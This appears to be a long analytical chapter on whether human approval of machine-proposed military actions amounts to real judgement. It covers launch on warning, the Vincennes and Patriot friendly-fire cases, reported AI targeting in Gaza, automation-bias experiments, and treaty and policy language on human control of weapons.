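The surest way to avoid launching on a false alarm is to stop launching on warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to remove launch on warning from its war plans and take its land-based missiles off alert. Each silo already has a safety switch that prevents a launch during maintenance. In 1991 crews used these switches to disable 450 older missiles within two days. A commission under General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, proposed postures that would give leaders 24 to 72 hours to decide.

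The main objection is that this would weaken deterrence. An enemy might be more tempted to attack the silos if he knew they would still hold missiles when his warheads arrived. Some analysts see an advantage in haste. According to Blair, a 2019 report from the Pentagon's think tank described the risk that a rushed president might escalate rashly as useful, because Russia would have to take it into account.

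The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate, whatever happened to the silos. Falcone and colleagues add that, in simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hundreds of the land-based missiles would probably survive as well. This is a strong answer about the weapons, but somebody also has to survive to give the order. Critics of launch on warning disagree about whether the command system would last, and they need to settle this before they can persuade the Pentagon. The Union cites the government's assurance that it would, whereas Blair, who also wanted to end launch on warning, thought it would probably collapse within minutes or hours and wanted a sturdier one built.

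Officials have also warned that if both countries took their missiles off alert, each might race to re-alert first in a crisis, and the race could itself start a war. The Union of Concerned Scientists answers that a country with no plan to launch on warning would have no reason to re-alert. That is logical, but it requires leaders to trust the plan during a crisis. Blair estimated that crews could switch all the missiles off in about half a day, and switching them back on would take about as long, so frightened leaders could easily change their minds.

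A government could avoid the race to re-alert by giving up the option of launching on warning while keeping its missiles ready to fire, but other countries would have no way to verify the change. American presidents may also be unable to take missiles off alert by themselves. The 2001 edition of the National Security Archive's launch-on-warning history notes that Congress had prohibited this in defense legislation since 1996.

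Winnefeld's "decide under attack" proposal would let the president order a response that begins a few hours later. The president would cancel it if no warheads landed, but the surviving forces would carry it out if warheads killed him. An enemy therefore could not hope to escape retaliation by confusing him or killing him quickly.

This changes what the president has to judge in his seven minutes. Suppose he gave a delayed order in half of all false alarms but cancelled 99% of those orders when nothing landed. His overall *f* would be 0.005, much lower than most people could hope to achieve by studying a warning more closely. He would also know before the deadline whether there had been an attack, which better sensors cannot guarantee.

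The arrangement resembles the Soviet preliminary command, which leaders could give as a precaution and which might stay in force after their deaths. Winnefeld insists that it would not be automatic, because the president would remain in control. That is true while the president is alive and can reach his forces. The danger is that, after a false alarm, he dies or loses communications before he can cancel the order. Winnefeld thinks this is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. But Falcone and colleagues, who support his idea, point out that an attacker might bring it about by faking a warning on several systems and then cutting communications. They think the delay and the backup communications would make this hard.

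Winnefeld would still let a president launch immediately if the president were certain that the attack was real. The Union of Concerned Scientists maintains that such certainty is impossible until nuclear weapons explode. If that is right, no president could properly use the immediate option, but he would still have it during those seven minutes, and advisers might urge him to use it.

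## Whether operators judge the targets that machines propose

Launch on warning has never been used, but crews operating conventional weapons have fired at aircraft that a computer tracked or labelled for them. Inquiries have since compared what the crews believed with what the computer recorded.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried AEGIS, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. AEGIS can be set to fire by itself, but that morning the captain made the decision to fire.

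The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the episode from the ship's data tapes. About seven minutes passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for less than four of those minutes, and General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that Rogers really had less than one minute to decide. Meanwhile, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had fouled, and a full turn at 30 knots had made it heel sharply.

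Rogers's crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The tapes show that the aircraft climbed the whole way and had reached almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The crew identified it as an F-14 because of a military transponder code that appeared briefly on one operator's indicator. He had left the instrument set to the range of the airfield, so it may have picked up a different aircraft on the ground there. AEGIS never linked that code to the airliner.

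The petty officer who kept reporting a descent can't have been reading his display, which would have shown a climb. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously changed the data to fit one. The officer who passed his reports to Captain Rogers had the altitude on a console in front of him and didn't check it. He said he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

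The crew trusted each other too much and the computer too little, so this was not automation bias. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied on the system's data alone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian, but that seems to be wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that AEGIS could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement.

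People on a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft more accurately. Two of its crew thought it was a civilian flight, and their captain decided that it was no threat. He had noted that it was at 11,000 feet, that it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals, and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He had roughly the same few minutes to decide, though his problem was easier because the aircraft's path would not bring it close to his ship.

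Rogers probably made a fresh judgement, although he based it on false information. His air-defence officer wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because he had no electronic evidence of a fighter. He would presumably have let the aircraft go if it had answered his warnings or turned away.

The reviewers disagreed about whether accurate information would have changed Rogers's mind. Crist told the US Department of Defense that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and without the F-14 label it would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile". He thought Rogers had every right to suspect it "until proved otherwise". Crowe was defending Rogers, but if he is right, nothing on the ship's consoles could have saved the airliner, and the response was closer to automatic than Rogers's hesitation suggests.

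Crowe's first account of the incident repeated the crew's mistakes. When Fogarty's report appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe had told the public the aircraft was diving and outside its usual air corridor.

### The Patriot batteries

Fifteen years later, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American missile crews made the opposite mistake and trusted the computer too much. Their Patriot batteries, which the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explained in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

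The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, but no answer came, and the crew fired.

Nearly everything the battery's crew knew came from the system that had made the mistake. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that they fitted a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's transponder had failed without the aircrew knowing, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second signal that coalition aircraft used. The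 battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The UK Ministry of Defence found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus their training on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The two findings are compatible, because those procedures left the crew little to decide.

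After this, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but the crews put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody switched them to ready. Then radar interference created the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley writes that the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a target, found the F-18 and destroyed it.

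The system could not have fired without that order, but the officer did not know that it gave permission to shoot. By Elizabeth Anscombe's test, readying the launchers was intentional but firing was not. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley attributed the board's view to hindsight.

The Army's researchers concluded that crews had lost "effective control", which Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* defines as operators, not the system, being the ultimate decision-makers. One reason was their training. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the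 system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the mistaken target. Hawley wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", meaning that the crew is present but makes no difference.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In both air-defence cases, investigators had tapes, wreckage or witnesses who gave their names. The evidence about Israeli targeting in Gaza is much thinner.

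In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an artificial intelligence system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists and did not have to check why it had chosen someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

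If that is accurate, operators could reject a target only if the target was a woman, and the review would never catch a man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. This matters because the article put the system's error rate at 10 per cent, which an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described as more troubling than the 20 seconds.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the report. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists, that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts", and that analysts had orders to examine each target independently. In its reply to the Guardian, which had also covered the story, the IDF said that it directed strikes only at military targets and followed the rules on proportionality and precautions. A few days later, a spokesman defended the use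 of Lavender to collect and analyse information (UPI, 2024).

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) observes that the two accounts partly agree. In both, software assesses first and a person follows, but the accounts differ on what that person does. Both could be true, since the army described what its orders require and the source described what one officer did.

The sourcing is limited. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* relays the claims of unnamed intelligence officers, and the 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own habit, not an average. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. By contrast, the Amsterdam judges who called Uber's human review symbolic could require Uber to prove otherwise.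 Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding concerns the information reviewers received, not how they reviewed it.

The workload makes short reviews plausible, though. The Guardian reported that the database had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, a dozen officers would need about nine months. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence office also told the news website Middle East Eye that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all".

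American forces may now face the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites press reports that the forces used Anthropic's Claude, a commercial AI model, inside their Maven targeting software during the 2026 war with Iran. The software let them strike more targets than human analysts could have handled alone. The group says that targeting errors occurred and that it remains unclear whether analysts could really assess the software's recommendations. In March 2026, senators asked the Secretary of War about civilian casualties. This account is second-hand, and it does not show whether software or people caused any particular error, or how much time anyone had to approve a target.

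### When researchers make the machine wrong

Inquiries look at cases that went badly, so we cannot learn from them how often people approve a machine's mistakes. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they choose when the machine is wrong.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to point out, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed its wrong instructions about 65 per cent of the time, although other instruments contradicted it and they knew that those instruments were always right.

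In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues used a task closer to targeting. Over 500 people in two experiments saw a rapid series of photographs, each marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian. They then had to identify one of the targets as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether a drone should fire. A robot gave them random advice. When it contradicted their judgement, people changed their minds in well over half of cases, and their accuracy fell from around 70 per cent to around 50, no better than guessing. It was reasonable to consider a second opinion, since they had seen each picture for less than a second and could not look again, but they were wrong to assume that the robot's advice was based on more than they had seen.

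Experience with AI has an uneven effect on how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public at home, not trained operators, but a soldier who has taken a short course may be like those who knew a little.

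In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested automation bias in 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a large language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who received sound advice. They evidently caught many of the errors, since accepting them all would have lowered their scores far more. But they still accepted some, even with about 12 minutes per case, so having time does not prevent automation bias.

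Having more time seems to help people judge a machine's proposals. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI system's prediction of whether a student would pass a course, then gave them between 10 and 25 seconds to make their own judgement. With more time, people were more likely to reject a wrong prediction. This suggests that people start from the machine's answer and need time to move away from it. The study was small and the stakes were low, but it varied the time people had to decide, which is the factor that arguments about hurried approval most depend on.

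### Why an approval may add nothing

The chapter on missile warnings measured judgement by how much more often a person approves real attacks than false ones. Four conditions can nearly eliminate that difference, and the cases involved different combinations of them.

| | Evidence apart from the machine's label | What happens if the person is unsure | Number of cases | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
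| Vincennes | On the consoles, but unread | Fire | One aircraft, during a gun battle | The ship might be hit |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Almost none | Fire | Vast numbers of friendly flights | The battery might be hit |
| Gaza, as reported | Raw intelligence that officers did not have to read | Approve | Tens of thousands of people | No immediate danger to the reviewer |

The most important obstacle is the lack of independent evidence. An operator who sees only the machine's conclusion can do no better than the machine, however conscientious he is. The Patriot crew could have watched their symbol for an hour without learning that it represented a Tornado, unless the label changed.

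Defaulting to approval makes this worse. Rogers had to find proof that the aircraft was harmless, and its radio silence counted against it. If the rule had been to hold fire until there was evidence that the aircraft was hostile, the same silence would have mattered much less. In practice, the default determines the outcome whenever the evidence is poor or time runs out.

A heavy caseload leaves less time for each case and teaches people to expect the machine to be right. An officer who has approved 500 correct labels sees less reason to check the next one. Patriot crews had a related problem, which General Michael Vane described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

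Finally, there may be a penalty for delay. The Vincennes was in the Gulf a year after an Iraqi jet hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 of its crew. The Vincennes's officers knew that waiting could get people killed, but no crew in the region had a comparable memory of shooting down an airliner. People will lean towards the mistake that is less vivid and less likely to be punished, even if no one orders them to.

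### Remedies that people have tried

In the laboratory experiment reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong instructions from the machine as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced these errors but did not help people notice problems that the machine had not reported. This limit on training is a concern for supervisors on the loop, because their job is to notice problems.

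The same researchers had more success with accountability. In another experiment published that year, they told students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors of both kinds, which supports what defenders of the first view say about accountability. Accountability worked because the students, unlike the Patriot crew, had other instruments to check.

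A third approach makes people think before they can accept the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the advice immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so an army that adopted one would have to stop its crews from bypassing it.

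Explanations and warnings may do less than designers hope. Tesla responded to crashes involving its driver-assistance software by recalling two million cars in December 2023 and adding more prominent alerts. According to Kahn and colleagues, drivers found the instructions easy to ignore, and the American road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

Field trials on weapons are rarer. After 2003 the Army added oversight to Patriot's chain of command, put incidents like the two shootdowns into its training, and taught crews to question the system's labels. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. But he reported that the same sort of mistake still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. The courses were hardly any longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs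 before they became proficient.

The standby procedure, which was meant to guarantee a second look, led to the loss of the F-18. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission. This prevented further shootdowns, but Hawley thought it also made Patriot ineffective, because a ballistic missile would often have landed before permission came. His view was not tested, because no more ballistic missiles arrived.

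Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. They cite no trial of the idea. The Patriot crew had a minute, and the officer quoted by +972 took 20 seconds, so both would have met this requirement. A minimum might prevent the worst designs, but it wouldn't ensure that people have evidence to examine in that time.

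### When waiting kills the defenders

Designers of air defences can reasonably reply that if the symbol on the Patriot screen had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay that would have saved the Tornado would probably have killed the Patriot crew. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because judging each one would overwhelm the operators. He warns against trusting the machine too little as well as too much.

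Patriot also performed very well against real missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. Commanders had feared that the missiles might carry chemical warheads. Someone who weighed the three dead airmen against the soldiers those missiles might have killed could reasonably prefer the automatic system to a slower one.

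But there are other alternatives. The Defense Science Board noted that the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engagement. With up to 60 batteries watching the sky, the system had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate would eventually kill someone. The Board thought that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never made, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also recommended better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would have helped the Tornado without slowing the battery down.

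People also make mistakes without machines. In the Board's third case of friendly fire, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. On the Vincennes, the crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right. If the aim is only to kill fewer people by mistake, an automatic check that blocked launches at climbing aircraft might have done more good than another officer.

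Such a check would still depend on what its designers had thought of. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles, which fly quite differently from aircraft and leave little time for judgement, did not protect the F-18. The batteries that shot it down were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, and the computer classified the F-18 as one.

The argument from urgency is also limited to cases like that of a ship or battery that may be destroyed in less than a minute. An intelligence officer going through a list of names is in no such danger. If he spends 20 seconds on each name, it is because someone has decided how many he should get through.

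## What the rules on weapons demand of the human decision

Whoever decides how many targets an officer must get through has to follow rules, including national laws, promises to other governments and the law of war. Some require only that a person act before anyone uses the weapon. A stricter rule, often different by only a few words, would also require that the person have the time, information and freedom to judge.

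### "Positive human actions"

Congress stated American policy on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. According to the passage quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

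A positive action is one a person has to take, such as turning a key, rather than one he could take to stop a process already under way. Congress required positive action in carrying out the president's decision, after he has made it. A launch crew that turned its keys on any valid order would fully satisfy that requirement. The policy assumes that the president decides, but it sets no conditions for how. He could decide in six minutes based on a single alarm, so launch on warning satisfies the policy.

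Another safeguard in the same sentence is validating communications from command authorities. This guards against a forged order from the president, but not against a mistaken one.

The quoted statement of policy mentions neither judgement nor control, though supporters have read both into the provision. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop it, claimed in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it maintains "human judgment over critical decisions". The Center for AI Policy described it as keeping nuclear weapons under meaningful human control.

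It is also fairly weak as law. Congress wrote "should", and the section is headed a "Sense of Congress" in *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI legislation. The policy also covers only AI, whereas Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine needed only sensors and a simple computer. Congress treated the principle of human action as already existing and said the government should not let AI erode it.

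### Promises to keep control

Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected section 1638 with a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. At that meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is better in one respect because it covers the decision itself and not only its execution.

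Neither government defined "control", but the word "maintain" suggests that they believed they already had it. Launch on warning was still an option in American war plans at the time, so Biden's officials presumably thought that a president who used it would be in control. The promise rules out letting a machine decide to launch, but it would be hard to argue that it also rules out a president deciding in six minutes.

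France and the United Kingdom have promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to the staff who assess a warning. They would break it if software assessed the warning and gave the president a confidence level without anyone checking the assessment. But an officer who merely read the software's conclusion aloud would arguably count as involved.

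The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, quotes both promises in its preamble. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems countries use to command their nuclear forces. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to declare that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

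The preamble expresses concern that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows", particularly at the decision to launch. The operative paragraphs don't mention time, though, and launch on warning would probably satisfy them. The Assembly can hardly have meant that a warning system initiates a decision when its alarm gives the president six minutes to answer, because then every alarm that prompts a leader to choose would break the rule, even a correct one.

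General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and most of the countries this one concerns voted against it. According to the United Nations' record of the committee vote, 118 states were in favour, 9 were against and 44 abstained. Those against included six of the nine countries with nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of the six had already made the promises quoted in the preamble. They may have objected less to human control than to the United Nations supervising it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's complaint that a companion resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime".

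### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Campaigners wanted a standard that a token approval would not meet. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called on the British government to guarantee such control over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 paper for the group. Almost everyone rejects a weapon that applies force with no human control at all. The word "meaningful" was meant to also rule out relying on a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts him, without understanding what is going on, since he does not have substantial control either.

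People who adopted the phrase disagreed about how much time the human needs to decide. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics, gave the strictest version in 2014. It wanted the commander or operator to be fully aware of the situation, take an active mental part in the attack, have "sufficient time for deliberation" about the target, and be able to call the attack off quickly. A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode would fail this test, as would most approvals given in a few seconds.

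Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a looser version in 2015. Under their proposal, operators should make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to know that the attack is lawful, and be trained on a properly tested weapon. The proposal sets no separate condition about time, so an operator who already knew enough might meet it in ten seconds.

Article 36's 2016 list included "timely" human judgement. This requires the judgement to come soon enough, but it doesn't guarantee more time to make it. An approval given one second before the deadline is timely even if nobody has thought about it.

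Diplomats have since moved away from the phrase and begun to write of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In September 2026, campaigners at the UN talks in Geneva held an event whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", as listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

### Appropriate levels of judgement

The United States has never accepted "meaningful human control". Its rule for autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal reviews.

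This rule does mention judgement, and American officials explained why in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks. They described an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. They wrote that he would be exercising little judgement, if any.

Poor practice can still easily satisfy the directive. Designers must make judgement possible, but an operator with 300 names to get through may not exercise any. Because the required judgement is "over the use of force", a commander may have exercised it when he sent the weapon out, even if no one judged the particular target. The department itself decides what level of judgement is appropriate.

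The Lieber Institute's article suggests that a flexible standard might be needed, because a gun that shoots down drones in a dangerous area may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. That is surely right, since a single minimum time for the human decision would be either too short to be useful for the munition or so long that it could kill the people relying on the gun. American diplomats argue that the law of war already requires human judgement where it matters, in telling combatants from civilians, weighing harm to civilians against military advantage, and taking precautions. They add that enemies may not accept the same limits, and that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the weapon does.

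The argument from existing law could support a stricter rule. If the law already requires someone to weigh the harm to civilians, an officer who checks only whether a target is male has not met that requirement, and putting this in writing would place no new burden on an army that obeys the law. The argument about enemies is stronger, but it applies to every limit on weapons, and states usually answer it by negotiating limits for both sides.

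At the talks in March 2026, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that many delegations objected. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado acted in good faith, which is a low bar here because it concerns an operator's honesty and not what he is in a position to know.

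Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, who wrote the Lieber Institute's article, think the American approach may work for short engagements in which operators can concentrate. They doubt it would work at the volume of targets reported from Gaza. They expect the standard to become "more formal than substantive" without additions such as minimum review protocols and stricter control of high-risk functions.

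### The text agreed in Geneva

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons and agreed on them in September 2026. The text is not binding. Washington had sought flexibility in it on human judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

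The chairman's summary in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure that the weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. It also includes measures specifying how people exercise that control and judgement.

In the final week, the phrase "human judgment and control" in earlier drafts became "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly applied to control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the United Nations meeting, had asked for "human" to apply to both. Greece preferred the old order but told the meeting that it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

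Other changes affected what an operator can find out about a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. An operator who cannot learn why a system picked a target has less to base a judgement on. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the group adopted its report, the chairman explained that because it is difficult to ensure that someone understands a weapon, the amended draft would require only that the weapon "can be understood". Like the American directive, this wording makes judgement possible but does not require anyone to exercise it.

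Türkiye told the United Nations meeting that it understood the references to control and human judgement to create no new legal standard and not to require "constant direct human control". It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On this view, people can make the decision in advance, so a state that holds it would have no difficulty accepting a clause about the operator's time.

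The definition of the weapons leaves a larger gap. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Before the group adopted its final definition, the chairman told the United Nations meeting that a system's capability matters, not its purpose. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode would therefore seem to be covered, since it can also fire by itself. But software that only lists people for officers to approve and pilots to bomb does not itself engage a target. Lavender, as +972 described it, would therefore seem to fall outside the text, although the officers' approvals were reportedly close to a formality.

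### The Red Cross and the November conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supports requiring human judgement but does not rely on it alone. In August 2026, before the final changes, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

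The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's example was a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change status, so a commander's decision to attack tanks stays valid for longer.

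These limits make it safer to decide in advance, and they do not depend on how carefully an operator reads his screen. But they apply only to autonomous weapons, so the first ban would not apply if an officer approved each human target, however little he knew about the person.

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* put the number at around 100 in November, when the convention's members held their review conference. Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed immediate treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

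On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. Government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The UN disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

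The governments also disagree about who should decide what form human control takes. In September, Russia told the United Nations meeting that human control matters, but that "specific forms and methods of such control should be left up to states". At the same meeting, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If each army decides for itself what counts as judgement, an army that allows 20 seconds for a decision can claim to comply as easily as one that allows an hour.

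### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

A supplier can also write limits into a contract. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted its agreement with the Defense Department to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute's article.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department answered that the law already governs what the armed forces may do, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Both arguments are serious. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such power over a company that supplies the military. However, the word "lawful" adds little protection if the law does not specify how much judgement a person must exercise.

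After the talks broke down, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked these measures because she thought the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the company's challenge. Neither ruling depended on how much human judgement a weapon needs.

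OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, and that agreement referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, so the agreement is as open to interpretation as the directive's word "appropriate".

Anthropic's proposed limit was firmer, but it applied only to weapons with no human in the loop. The American forces that reportedly used Claude in their targeting software during the war with Iran had analysts to assess its recommendations. If those analysts had approved every recommendation within seconds, all the concerns about token approval would have applied, but the weapons would not have been fully autonomous. The two sides were arguing about mechanised responses, and a ban on those would not cover automatic ones, such as approvals given within seconds.

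### The rules compared

The last column of the table shows whether a person could satisfy each rule by approving an action too quickly, or with too little information, to judge the case. The decision to launch on warning can be an approval of this kind.

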